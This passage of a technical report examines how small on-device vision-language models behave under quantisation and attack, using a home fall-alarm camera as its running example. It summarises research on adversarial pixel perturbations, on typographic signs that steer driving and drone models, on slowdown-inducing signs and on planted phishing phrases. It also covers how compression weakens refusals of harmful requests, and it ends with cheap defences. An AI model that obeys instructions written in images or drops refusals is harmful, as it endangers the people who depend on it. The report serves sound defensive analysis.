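Every model used the same encoder, so the smaller language models made poorer use of the same kind of visual features. Endo and Yeung-Levy suspect that a small model has too little capacity to learn all the ways of examining a picture that a general training set requires. Further training on a single task, writing captions, reduced the loss. A model trained for one narrow question, such as whether someone is on the floor, might therefore lose less than a small general assistant, but Endo and Yeung-Levy did not test this.

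In commercial model families, a smaller model sometimes outperforms a larger one on a particular subject. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models from four families on 29,386 questions. The smaller model beat its larger relative by at least five questions in 375 of 10,434 subject-level comparisons, or 3.6 percent. About a third of these 375 differences were statistically significant before any correction for the number of comparisons.

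Small models sometimes beat larger ones by a wide margin. On questions that require combining several views of a scene, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL beat the 32-billion-parameter version by 21.8 points. Saxena and colleagues also cite the developer's report, in which accuracy on a counting test fell from 88.4 percent at 2 billion parameters to 80.5 percent at 8 billion. Size may not be the cause, since models in a family may also differ in training data and image processing. Still, a buyer who needs a model to count pills has good reason to test the small one first.

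Studies of hallucination, in which a model reports something that isn't in the picture, also differ on whether larger models do better. *DASH* (2025) searches for pictures that lead a VLM to claim that an absent object is present. The 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL were about equally vulnerable, at 18 and 19 percent. *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026) tests whether models can detect hallucinations about medical images. Accuracy rose with size in all four model families, but a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma, which Google built for medicine.

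Models of every size often give the usual answer even when the image contradicts it. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) altered pictures of familiar things so that the usual answer was wrong, and five leading models still gave it about 76 percent of the time. *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (2026) used software diagrams whose arrows contradicted what the labels suggested. Larger Qwen3 models did better on the simpler diagrams, but larger InternVL3.5 models did worse. On the more complex diagrams, most of the larger open models scored below the 2-billion-parameter versions.

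As models grow, some errors can become more common while others become less common. *Investigating VLM Hallucination from a Cognitive Psychology Perspective* (2025) reports that most larger models were more sycophantic (more likely to go along with a misleading question) but less swayed by appeals to authority. A person typing questions into an app may run into either problem, while a program that asks the same neutral question every minute avoids both.

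Size does seem to affect how well a designer can correct these habits. One common remedy is putting worked examples in the prompt. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested this with pictures that contradict what models have learned to expect. Sixteen examples raised accuracy on those pictures by 27.2 points for a 235-billion-parameter model and 15.1 points for a 32-billion-parameter one. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less, and shuffling the example answers made little difference to their accuracy, which suggests they barely used the content of the examples. If even smaller models behave the same way, showing the living-room camera a few pictures of people lying on the floor may teach it how to format its answer without making it any better at recognising a fall.

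## Does the compressed model behave like the one that was tested?

Developers usually test a model with its weights stored at 16 or 32 bits. They then ship a quantised copy, sometimes with token compression as well, because the original would be too large or too slow for a phone or camera. The published score applies to the shipped copy only if compression leaves the answers mostly unchanged, and sometimes it doesn't. Ramesh and colleagues' fall detector, for example, lost much of its accuracy when they converted it to 8-bit numbers.

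VisionPsy-Nano's headline scores come from full-precision weights, as is usual. In an appendix, Hashmi and colleagues repeat the 17 benchmarks with the language model stored in other formats and the encoder and projector kept at 8 bits. The table shows some of the results, with changes in the average score given in points out of 100.

| Language model format | Calibrated | Size of whole model, MB | Change, full version | Change, Flash |
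|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | not applicable | 1,666 | 0 | 0 |
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | no | 520 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| 5-bit (Q5_K_M) | no | 414 | −0.12 | −0.52 |
| 5-bit (Q5_K_M) | yes | 414 | −0.59 | −0.07 |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | yes | 393 | −0.24 | −0.53 |
| 4-bit (IQ4_NL) | yes | 348 | −0.96 | −0.97 |
| 4-bit (Q4_0) | no | 348 | −2.85 | −2.52 |
| 3-bit (IQ3_M) | yes | 344 | −1.36 | −1.57 |

For a calibrated format, software runs sample inputs through the model to find which weights matter most, then rounds those more carefully. Q4_0 loses almost three times as much accuracy as IQ4_NL at the same size, and more than the 3-bit format, so the label "4-bit" is a poor guide to how well a model will work. The phones in the timing tests ran Q4_0 because every model in the comparison supports it without calibration. A developer who ships Q4_K_M instead should get better answers, but the published waiting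 times were measured with Q4_0.

Differences of half a point in this table are probably noise, since calibrating the 5-bit format made the full version slightly worse and Flash slightly better. The average can also stay the same when behaviour changes. Before the last stage of training, the full version got stuck repeating itself on 17 of 395 prompts designed to provoke long answers. Afterwards it did so on one, but its average was unchanged. A small change in the average after quantisation is therefore weak evidence that the model still behaves the same way.

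### Where rounding does harm

Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs x by a table of weights W. Quantisation replaces W with W + E, where E holds the rounding errors, so the layer's output becomes

(W + E)x = Wx + Ex.

The extra term Ex does little harm while it is small compared with Wx. Unusually large weights can make Ex larger. In a block with labels 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.43 becomes 0.4. One very large weight can widen the block's range so that the labels are 0.5 apart, and the same 0.43 might then become 0.2.

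Errors in the vision encoder affect everything that follows, because the language model receives only the altered features, not the image. The projector also handles every visual token, but it is so small that compressing it saves almost no memory. The language model has most of the weights, so developers usually compress it the most.

The language model scores each possible next word. Suppose "yes" scores 2.1 and "no" scores 2.0 for a frame from the living room. If rounding lowers the score for "yes" by 0.2, the answer changes to "no" and the alarm doesn't sound. If "yes" had led by 5 points, the same error would have changed nothing. Rounding mostly changes answers when the scores are close, as they are likely to be when a woman is half hidden behind a sofa. It also shifts the model's confidence, so a deferral threshold chosen for the full-precision model may send different cases to a reviewer.

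In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) compressed only the encoder and projector of LLaVA-1.5, which has 7 billion parameters. On GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, accuracy fell from 54.1 to 51.8 percent with 4-bit weights and to 47.5 percent when they pruned half the weights.

Elluru and colleagues also ranked the model's internal components by how much each contributed to the answers. After 4-bit rounding, the 25 most important components stayed largely the same, with an overlap of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 25 least important were mostly different, with an overlap of 0.12, compared with 0.44 after pruning. A quantised model can therefore compute its answers somewhat differently from the original. This gives some reason to expect it to make mistakes on different pictures than the original does, though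 they didn't test that.

### Five small models on two Jetson boards

Most of this evidence comes from larger models. Guo, Zhao and colleagues note in *SPEED-Q* that researchers have rarely studied aggressive quantisation of VLMs with 1 to 2 billion parameters. One recent exception is *Rethinking Small VLM Quantization* (2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. In it, Shin, Kim and colleagues ran five small models on two NVIDIA boards, the Jetson Orin NX with 16 GB of memory and the faster AGX with 64 GB. A third board, the Orin Nano, ran out of memory. They attribute this to the extra memory needed while converting the weights, so a model whose file fits on a device may still fail to run there.

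Shin and colleagues compared a 16-bit baseline with five compressed configurations:

- the language model at 4 bits
- the projector at 8 bits
- the encoder at 8 bits
- the language model at 4 bits and the projector at 8
- the language model at 4 bits and the encoder at 8

They scored each on MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions about images, which has a maximum score of 2,800. The table shows how the score changed when they stored the language model at 4 bits, and how long the encoder took on the NX board before and after they stored it at 8 bits.

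| Model | Language model, billion parameters | Score change, NX | Score change, AGX | Encoder time on NX, milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 1.72 | +2.8% | +4.3% | 395 → 684 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 2.93 | +2.2% | +2.4% | 1,423 → 4,297 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 2.61 | −3.7% | −3.6% | 312 → 1,204 |
| Kosmos-2.5 | 0.85 | −1.6% | −1.8% | 11,029 → 12,644 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 0.49 | −16.2% | −11.4% | 720 → 1,879 |

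Shin and colleagues tested five hypotheses, the first of which was that 4-bit rounding hurts smaller models more. They rejected it because PaliGemma2 lost accuracy while the smaller Qwen model gained some. They concluded that a model's design matters more than its size, and that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their sub-networks for each token, are less affected by rounding than dense models, which use all their weights.

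That conclusion depends on counting Qwen3-VL-2B as a mixture-of-experts model. Elluru and colleagues, who also tested it, describe it as dense. This leaves DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny as the only mixture-of-experts model in the study, and one model is too little evidence for a general rule. Qwen3-VL-2B's uncompressed score also differed by 38 points between the two boards, so its 56-point gain on one of them may be largely noise. The smallest language model lost by far the most, but the results for the other four don't follow the order of their sizes, so the original hypothesis remains open.

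The loss in LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B is the most worrying result for a fall alarm. On the NX board, its perception score, which covers tasks such as recognising and counting objects, fell from 1,211 to 968, while its reasoning score rose from 151 to 174. VisionPsy-Nano, with a language model of similar size, lost less than 3 points out of about 62 in its worst 4-bit format. The two studies used different models, benchmarks and quantisation software, so it's unclear which difference explains the gap. A developer can't assume that a small model will stay accurate when stored in 4 bits because another one did.

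The hypothesis about hardware was that the models would rank in the same order of accuracy on both boards. They did in every configuration, but Shin and colleagues go too far in concluding that developers don't need to recheck accuracy on each board. The order was easy to preserve because the models' scores were far apart, even though the 4-bit LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B scored 1,142 on one board and 1,214 on the other. The maker of a fall alarm needs to know the error rate of one model on one chip, which a ranking doesn't provide.

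Compression can also make a model slower, which a test of accuracy alone would not reveal. Four of the five models use an encoder from the SigLIP family. Storing those encoders at 8 bits changed accuracy little but made them 1.7 to 3.9 times slower on the NX board and up to 4.7 times slower on the AGX. Shin and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a poor match between SigLIP, the BitsAndBytes quantisation software and the boards' chips, rather than to SigLIP alone. With PaliGemma2, the extra delay is about 0.9 seconds, which could be too long for a robot that has to stop.

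Kosmos-2.5 has a different kind of encoder, which slowed by only 15 percent. But that encoder already took 11 seconds, so the slowdown added 1.6 seconds, more than PaliGemma2's did. Like PaliGemma2, VisionPsy-Nano uses a SigLIP-family encoder at 8 bits, but it runs on different software, so the same slowdown may not occur on phones.

Storing the language model at 4 bits cut memory use by 22 to 48 percent in the three models for which Shin and colleagues give figures, less than the 50 percent they had predicted. It also made each output token take 10 to 56 percent longer, because the boards had to convert the weights back to a longer format before using them. This adds little delay to a one-word answer, but Qwen3-VL-2B also used 55 percent more energy on the NX board, which would matter for a battery-powered camera.

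Finally, Shin and colleagues tested whether the effects of compressing two parts add up. When they compressed the language model and projector together, the combined effect was within 4 points of the sum of the separate effects. When they compressed the language model and encoder together, PaliGemma2 lost 71 points on the NX board, compared with the 55 predicted by adding the separate losses. On the AGX board, it lost 69 points, compared with a predicted 60. Because the extra loss appeared on both boards, it may be real, and a developer who has tested each compressed part separately still needs to test them together.

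### What compression does to refusals

Compression can also change which requests a model refuses. This matters little for an alarm that always sends the model the same question, but more for a phone assistant that accepts any picture and any request. Refusals also protect privacy when a developer has trained a model not to state a person's race or weight, as Kim and colleagues did.

Elluru and colleagues built a set of 420 harmful inputs, each paired with a harmless counterpart, to test refusals in LLaVA-v1.6-13B. The harm is in the text in 226 pairs, in the image in 150, and in words written inside the image in 44. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sorted the replies into coherent refusals, incoherent output, and compliance, meaning a coherent harmful answer.

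| Version of the model | Refusal, % | Incoherent, % | Compliance, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 39.0 | 0.0 | 61.0 |
| 10% of weights pruned | 37.0 | 1.4 | 61.6 |
| 20% pruned | 35.6 | 2.1 | 62.3 |
| 30% pruned | 31.7 | 3.8 | 64.4 |
| 50% pruned | 22.0 | 22.0 | 56.1 |
| 4-bit weights | 33.9 | 1.9 | 64.2 |

The half-pruned model refused little more than half as often as the original. Its compliance also fell, but only because more than a fifth of its replies made no sense, so it would score as the safest in the table on a test that counted only harmful answers. With 4-bit weights, the model refused about 21 fewer times out of 420, a much smaller change, and some of it could be chance.

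Developers can't easily prevent the loss by protecting one part of the model. Elluru and colleagues identified the 30 components that seemed most important for refusals and pruned half the weights in only those components. The model refused 32.5 percent of the harmful inputs, almost exactly the same share as when they pruned randomly chosen components.

Restoring a few of the pruned weights can recover some of the safety lost to pruning. In *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2025) pruned half the weights of six models with 7 to 11 billion parameters, then restored a small number that mattered for refusing harmful requests. In Qwen2.5-VL, pruning raised the share of unsafe responses from 1.9 to 14.5 percent, while the average score on two ordinary benchmarks fell only from 90.8 to 88.6. Restoring about two in every million pruned weights reduced unsafe responses to 11.0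 percent, still nearly six times the original rate. Across the six models, restoring weights recovered between 15 and 104 percent of the safety lost with this pruning method.

None of these models is small, so the percentages may not apply to one with half a billion parameters. A smaller model has fewer spare weights, so compression could do more damage, but the model may also have had less refusal training to lose. Qwen2.5-VL became less safe while its benchmark scores barely changed, which is a good reason to test refusals separately from benchmarks at any model size.

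### Pictures that fail only after token compression

An attacker can exploit the difference between the tested model and the shipped one. In *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) altered pictures with adversarial perturbations, which are pixel changes too small for most people to notice. The model usually still answered correctly when it used all its visual tokens, but was more likely to fail once software dropped or merged some of them.

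The attack works because many token compressors have to estimate which parts of a picture matter before the model answers. An alteration can make the compressor rate an important part as unimportant while hardly changing its content. The compressed model may then never receive that part, although the full model still reads it correctly.

Yan and colleagues tested four compressors on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using questions that the models could usually answer only by looking at the picture. The table shows average accuracy.

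| Model | All tokens, original → altered (%) | A third of the tokens, original → altered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 93.2 → 89.7 | 90.1 → 84.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.6 → 88.9 | 80.7 → 72.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5 → 85.3 | 86.0 → 75.6 |

When Qwen3.5-9B kept all its tokens, altering the pictures lowered its accuracy by less than one point, so a check on the full model would find almost nothing wrong. With a third of the tokens, the drop was 8 points. With a ninth or an eighteenth of the tokens, depending on the task, it was 17 points, but accuracy on the original pictures had already fallen to 65 percent, and few developers would ship a model compressed that far.

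Yan and colleagues also measured failures among only the pictures that the model answered correctly in three conditions: the original with all tokens, the altered version with all tokens, and the original after heavy compression. When the altered versions were compressed, LLaVA failed on 22.1 percent of these pictures, Qwen on 46.4 percent and InternVL on 40.4 percent. Compression seems to make the model more fragile even when the alterations don't target the compressor. When the researchers altered pictures for LLaVA without trying to affect which tokens the compressor kept, the model still failed on 14.5 percent.

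Detectors gave limited protection. Yan and colleagues set three detectors to wrongly flag 5 percent of unaltered pictures. The detectors caught 2.4, 13.4 and 49.7 percent of the altered ones. The weakest did worse than flagging 5 percent of pictures at random, even though it was given the correct answers, which a detector in a real product would not have.

The attacker needs detailed access to the model's vision encoder, which is easy to get when the encoder is public. The attacker also has to change the digital image before the model processes it, which is more realistic for an app that accepts uploaded documents than for a sealed camera. The attack relies on a compressor that chooses tokens separately for each image, which pixel shuffle doesn't do.

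These failures would be hard to investigate. If an app misread an altered form and an engineer ran the saved image through the full model, the answer would probably be correct, and the engineer might blame the user.

### Testing the version that ships

A useful test runs the same configuration as the product. The developer has to hold fixed:

- the weight file, including the format of the encoder, projector and language model and any calibration
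- the chip, and the version of the software that runs the model on it
- the resizing, tiling and token compression applied to each picture
- the prompt, the rule for choosing output words, the parser and any confidence threshold

Even a change that looks harmless can reduce accuracy. When Hashmi and colleagues applied Flash's reduced token budget to a model that hadn't been trained with it, accuracy fell, most sharply on documents.

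The developer should also compare the two versions frame by frame, because overall accuracy can stay the same while dangerous errors increase. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test frames show a fall. The full-precision model misses 10 falls and raises 40 false alarms, while the compressed model misses 25 falls and raises 25 false alarms. Both get 950 frames right, but the compressed model misses two and a half times as many falls, which could leave more people on the floor without help.

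Running 1,000 frames on a Pixel 9 would take less than two hours with Flash but more than 38 hours with the base model. The developer can save the frames and repeat the test whenever an update changes the weights, the software or the image processing.

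## How easily can the scene steer the answer?

Compression causes mistakes on whatever images the model happens to receive, but an attacker who can put something in front of the camera, or alter an image before the model processes it, can choose the image. The two main ways to do this are writing words in the scene and making computed changes to the pixels.

A typographic attack uses words in the image that the model can read. The words may act as false evidence, like a sign reading "mannequin" beside a woman on the floor, or as an instruction, like a sign telling a robot to proceed. Both can work because a VLM processes the picture and the operator's question as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in that sequence reliably gives the prompt more authority than words on a wall. Such a sign doesn't affect a conventional fall detector, which doesn't interpret text.

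The adversarial perturbations described in the previous section work by distorting the vision encoder's output. The encoder computes each feature from thousands of pixel values, so tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a feature if they all push it in the same direction. The language model then receives features that describe something other than what the image shows.

### How legible a sign has to be

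In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) measured how the appearance of written text affects its influence on vision-language models. They took 1,000 harmful requests from a public test collection, rendered each as black text on a white image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and told four models to follow the instructions in the image. Three were large hosted models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral-Large-3. The fourth, Qwen3-VL-4B, has 4 billion parameters, slightly too many to count as small. GPT-4o judged whether each reply complied with the request. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model complied with.

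| Form of the request | GPT-4o | Claude | Mistral | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | 35.6 | 46.6 | 85.0 | 48.9 |
| Image, 6-pixel font | 0.3 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 23.9 |
| Image, 10-pixel font | 6.4 | 21.6 | 73.5 | 43.1 |
| Image, 20-pixel font | 7.7 | 16.4 | 73.8 | 48.2 |
| Image, 20-pixel font, repeated | 6.0 | 18.0 | 74.5 | 43.4 |
| The same, moderately blurred | 5.5 | 14.9 | 73.5 | 38.3 |
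| The same, heavily blurred | 2.7 | 0.7 | 26.7 | 25.2 |
| The same, turned by 90 degrees | 4.8 | 9.2 | 39.9 | 18.2 |

Compliance rose steeply as font size increased from 6 to 10 pixels, then levelled off. Small differences above 10 pixels mean little, since the two runs at 20 pixels differed by almost 5 points for Qwen3-VL-4B. That model complied with text in images nearly as often as with typed text, while GPT-4o and Claude complied with text in images much less often.

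These sizes suggest roughly how large a sign an attacker would need in the living room. If the camera's 512-pixel frame covers six metres of the room, 10 pixels correspond to about 12 centimetres. The model couldn't read a handwritten note at that scale, so the attacker would need a poster. A small model that reduces the frame to 64 tokens may need even larger letters.

Balakrishnan and colleagues also looked for a way to predict which images would work. They used embedding models, which turn both texts and images into lists of numbers so that similar content gets similar lists. If v is the list for the image and t the list for the original text, both scaled to length 1, the distance between them is

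d = ‖v − t‖.

With one embedding model, the average distance fell from 1.265 for a 6-pixel font to 1.090 for a 28-pixel font. Across font sizes, the correlation between distance and compliance ranged from −0.71 to −0.93, depending on the models, where −1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Each correlation uses only twelve font sizes. Larger letters are easier to read and also reduce the distance, so the distance may be just another measure of legibility.

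*One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (Balakrishnan and Mendapara, 2026) tested this by altering the pixels of degraded images to bring them closer to the text. It used 50 of the same requests, chosen because GPT-4o and Claude had not complied with the degraded versions, so compliance by those two models could only rise. On heavily blurred images, Claude's compliance rose from 0 to 28 percent. With a 6-pixel font, GPT-4o's reading failures fell from 35 to 10, but its refusals rose from 10 to 28, and it complied only once. An attacker therefore has to both make the words readable and get the model to follow them.

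The woman on the floor is less protected than these refusals suggest. "Mannequin" isn't a harmful request, so a model trained to refuse harmful requests has no reason to reject it. The only obstacle may be whether the model can read the sign. Neither study tested how often a sign reverses a model's judgment of the rest of the picture, and the compliance rates are a poor guide to that.

A small model could be easier to steer with signs if it reads text better. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hid faint text in pictures given to three older models, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. The text had no effect because those models couldn't read even plain black text on a white background. VisionPsy-Nano is probably more exposed because its developer trained it to read documents on a phone.

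### Signs in front of robots

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested signs on models that control vehicles and drones in *CHAI*. Their attacker can't touch the vehicle or its software but knows the operator's instructions to the model. CHAI searches for wording, colours, size and placement that work across many images of a scene, because the attacker can't know which frame the camera will capture.

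The colours of a sign, as well as its words, can affect whether it misleads a model. In one example, a driving system using GPT-4o correctly stopped for pedestrians crossing the street when an attacker held up signs reading "Go Onward" and "Proceed". When the attacker changed only the colours of the "Proceed" sign, the system decided to drive on.

In simulation, the signs' best success rates were 95.5 percent for a drone tracking an object, 81.8 percent for driving and 72.8 percent for a drone choosing an emergency landing site. On a real robotic vehicle, the best rate was at least 87 percent. Signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, so a filter that looks for English commands would miss some of them. GPT-4o is far larger than any model that runs on a camera, so its results don't transfer directly. A model with half a billion parameters might fail to read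 the sign or be worse at ignoring it.

A sign can also do harm by delaying the right answer. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, searched for sentences that make a model write a much longer chain of reasoning before it answers. The effective sentences gave the model a separate problem to work through, while random text caused almost no delay. In one road scene, the model took 8.2 seconds to respond when the image contained random text and 47.7 seconds with an optimised sign.

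Han and colleagues then printed a sign on A3 paper and placed it just under two metres from a camera mounted on a robotic vehicle. The sign made Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking take 4.74 times as long, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking 2.06 times and Gemma3-27B 2.03 times. Each figure is the median of three measurements, taken with the vehicle standing still in an office, so the test shows that a printed sign can slow these models but not how often it would do so on a moving robot.

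None of those models is small. The "A3B" in Kimi's name means that about 3 billion parameters are active for each token, but the device has to hold the whole, larger model in memory. Han and colleagues suggest that models with limited reasoning ability may be less vulnerable. A fall alarm that needs only a one-word answer can avoid most of the problem by cutting off the reply after a few tokens.

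The designer still has to decide what happens when the model runs out of time. Han and colleagues recommend a safe fallback, which for a robot often means stopping. But an attacker can abuse the fallback. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) mentions attacks that keep a robot stopped with false but plausible warnings. In the living room, someone who triggered the fallback every minute could make the program phone the daughter so often that she switched it off.

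### A red light and a copy of the model

NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* gives the clearest example of a pixel attack on a small model. When PaliGemma 2, a 3-billion-parameter model, receives a photograph of a red traffic light and the fixed question "should I stop or go?", it answers "stop". The attacker can't change the question but has a complete copy of the model.

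The attacker's program calculates how each pixel affects the gap between the model's scores z for the two words,

g = z_go − z_stop,

and makes small changes that increase it. "Go" is e^g times as likely as "stop". After four steps g was −1.3, so "stop" was still about 3.7 times as likely. After eight steps g was 4.2 and "go" was 66 times as likely. After twenty steps g was 8.1 and "go" was about 3,400 times as likely.

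Deferral would not catch such a confident error. NVIDIA also used the method to make the model answer "eject". A parser that accepts only "stop" and "go" would reject "eject", but it would still accept the false "go".

Like the attack on token compression, this one changed a digital file, so it suits uploaded documents better than a sealed camera. NVIDIA also simulated a sticker by computing changes confined to a white square in the image. It concluded that such stickers were unlikely to work in practice because they depended on exact placement, lighting and camera noise. But an attacker can prepare for some of that variation. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) cites tests on driving models in which adversarial images changed the vehicle's path in 70 percent of physical trials. For now, a readable sign is a more practical way to attack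 a camera.

Published weights let an attacker test altered pictures in advance. Anyone can download VisionPsy-Nano and try thousands of them on their own computer, leaving no record on the victim's device. Keeping the weights secret helps less on a device than on a server. The provider of a hosted model could notice the strange queries and block the account. With an on-device model, an attacker can buy the same camera and test signs in front of it for weeks, and the local processing that keeps the owner's pictures from the provider also hides these tests.

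An attacker may need to copy only part of the model. Zini and colleagues altered images using only the vision encoder, which held between 1.6 and 18 percent of the parameters in the four models they tested. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, this took about 100 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics card, whereas using the whole model had produced nothing after 20 minutes. Small models are a particular concern because many use encoders from the same public families.

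They ran two attacks on 1,000 photographs. In the first they tried only to make the model's one-sentence description wrong, and in the second they tried to make the model describe a different, randomly chosen photograph. The table shows success rates when the program could change each pixel value by up to 5 percent of its range.

| Model | Parameters, billions | Description no longer matches, % | Description matches the attacker's choice, % |
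|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 3.0 | 99.8 | 41.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.7 | 93.7 | 9.2 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 4.1 | 93.0 | 2.0 |
| FastVLM-7B | 7.8 | 99.8 | 26.4 |

A small language model judged whether two descriptions meant the same thing, and random noise alone might have changed some of the descriptions too. Zini and colleagues didn't test whether an image made for one model works on another. The gap between the last two columns is still far too large to come from judging errors. Phi-3.5-Vision nearly always gave a wrong description, but hardly ever the one the attacker wanted.

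### Spoiling an answer and choosing one

Liu and Lao (2026) argue in *VisInject* that many studies exaggerate the danger by counting every changed answer as a success. An attack that produces nonsense then gets the same score as one that makes the model recommend the attacker's website. Their study is especially relevant to phones because all four of its models have roughly 3 billion parameters or fewer.

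Liu and Lao chose seven phrases to plant, including a web address, a request for a card number and a false claim about an election. For each one, they computed an image designed to make the models produce the phrase. A second network then turned that image into faint noise, which they added to seven ordinary photographs and screenshots. The noise changed each colour value by at most 16 levels out of 255. They asked up to fifteen open questions about each picture with and without the noise, which gave 6,615 pairs of answers.

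The noise changed 66.4 percent of the answers, but only 50 of them, or 0.756 percent, contained anything related to the attacker's phrase, and only two contained the phrase itself. An attacker who tried to plant a phishing link this way would almost always fail, and the usual success rates of 60 to 80 percent would not show this.

| Model | Pairs of answers | Wording changed, % | Substantially changed, % | Any attacker content, % |
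|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2,205 | 100.0 | 79.2 | 0.907 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 735 | 100.0 | 56.2 | 0.952 |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 1,470 | 98.6 | 63.0 | 1.565 |
| BLIP-2-OPT-2.7B | 2,205 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.000 |
| All four | 6,615 | 66.4 | 46.6 | 0.756 |

The 66.4 percent figure combines very different results. The noise never changed the answers of BLIP-2, an older design that supplied a third of the pairs, but it changed more than 99 percent of the other three models' answers. Leaving out BLIP-2 raises the share with any attacker content only to 1.1 percent, so the main sceptical finding, that attacker content rarely appears, still holds.

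The wording measure is too sensitive to show real harm. It flags a reply whose text is less than 85 percent similar to the original, and even a harmless change to a picture can alter the wording of a long reply. The share of substantially changed answers is a better guide, and it is about 70 percent without BLIP-2.

It's unclear why BLIP-2 was unaffected. Liu and Lao suggest that the noise may not suit its design, or that the model may remove the noise when it shrinks the image and compresses it into 32 tokens. The compression alone probably doesn't make a model immune, because InstructBLIP compresses images in the same way and Zhang and colleagues steered it with stronger noise computed for that model. A result of exactly zero could also come from a fault in the test, for instance if BLIP-2 gave the same reply whatever picture it received.

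A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged the substantial changes and the attacker content. Liu and Lao say they checked it against a "human labeller", but the labeller was Claude Opus 4.7, another language model. The two models' agreement score on attacker content was 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but they may still make the same mistakes. The count of exact phrases is more reliable because anyone can check it by searching the published answers, while the count of 50 depends on what DeepSeek classified as related.

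Other attackers have planted content much more often. Zhang and colleagues got a chosen web address into 22 to 31 percent of replies, and a promotional message into 33 to 51 percent. They used older models with up to 13 billion parameters, allowed pixel changes twice as large, and took between one and three and a half hours to compute each image on data-centre hardware. Liu and Lao's method needs much less computation to reuse, but its second network loses most of the detail of the phrase. Their low rate therefore applies to a general attack that needs little computation, and an attacker who takes the time to prepare one image for one model could exceed it.

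To make a fall alarm give the wrong answer, an attacker may only need a disturbance that pushes the model off the right one, because a yes-or-no verdict has only one wrong answer. Making a model produce a chosen sentence takes more precision, because every word has to be right. If a sentence has eight tokens and the attacker has an independent 50 percent chance of getting each one, the whole sentence appears only 0.4 percent of the time (0.5⁸ ≈ 0.004).

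The difficulty of an attack also depends on its aim. Some of the disturbed replies in VisInject described ordinary photographs as collages of text. If similar noise made the living room look like a collage to the model, it would most likely answer no to "Is a person lying on the floor?" An attacker who wants the system to miss a fall might therefore succeed without steering the model toward a particular answer. Causing a false alarm should be harder, because the noise would have to suggest a person who isn't there.

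VisInject did not test this. All its questions were open-ended, such as "Describe this image", and a changed description can still contain the right verdict. If "a woman lying on a carpet" becomes "a person stretched out on a rug", the alarm should still sound. The same noise could reverse well below 70 percent of verdicts, but the 0.756 percent figure is no reason to assume that the share is tiny, because it measures a different kind of success.

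Noise added to an image can make an app misread a form even when the attack fails to produce the intended phrase. When Liu and Lao added noise to a scanned shipping bill, DeepSeek-VL-1.3B didn't output the attacker's exact phrase, but it described the bill as a payment receipt, changed the company's name and listed bank details that its original answer hadn't mentioned.

### Defences that a small device can afford

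The defences that need the least computing limit what the model's reply can do. They take almost none and can save some. A program can stop the reply after a few tokens, accept only the expected words and treat a timeout as a failed reading. This stops most slowdowns and unexpected outputs such as "eject", but it can't detect a false "go" or a false "no".

Asking two opposite questions exposes a model that always says yes. It can also catch some disturbed verdicts, because two no answers are as inconsistent as two yes answers. On a Pixel 9 running Flash, asking both questions would take about 12 seconds of each minute instead of six, unless the software could reuse the processed picture. An attacker with a copy of the model could try to find noise that produces a consistent pair of wrong answers, though this should be harder than changing one answer.

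JPEG compression, which many cameras already use, removes some of the fine detail that pixel attacks need. Zhang and colleagues tested it on pictures with a hidden instruction to answer positively. MiniGPT-4 gave positive answers to 18 percent of questions about clean pictures and 44 percent of questions about altered ones. Compressing the altered pictures lowered their rate to 23 percent. Compression did little against a visible patch designed to survive such processing, which still produced positive answers 52 percent of the time.

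A stronger filter, DiffPure, reduced the figure for the patch to 25 percent. It uses an image generator to rebuild the picture, which is probably too slow and heavy for a phone that already needs seconds to run its VLM. Zhang and colleagues give no running times. They report that adding random noise worked about as well as JPEG, but their results contradict this, since the share of positive answers rose to 66 percent with noise.

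A device can also compare the encoder's output for a picture with its output for a flipped or compressed copy. The two should be similar unless the picture contains a fragile perturbation. For MiniGPT-4, the average similarity was 0.860 for clean pictures and 0.605 for perturbed ones, but for LLaVA the ranges overlapped too much for a reliable test. Each copy requires another run of the encoder. On the Jetson Orin NX that Shin and colleagues used, that would add about 0.3 seconds for PaliGemma2, which would be acceptable for a home camera, but 11 seconds for Kosmos-2.5.

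Developers can instead train a model on altered pictures so that it learns to resist them. This adds no delay once the model is on the device, but Zhang and colleagues warn that such training lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, especially in models that combine images and text. That loss matters more for a small model, which is less accurate to begin with.

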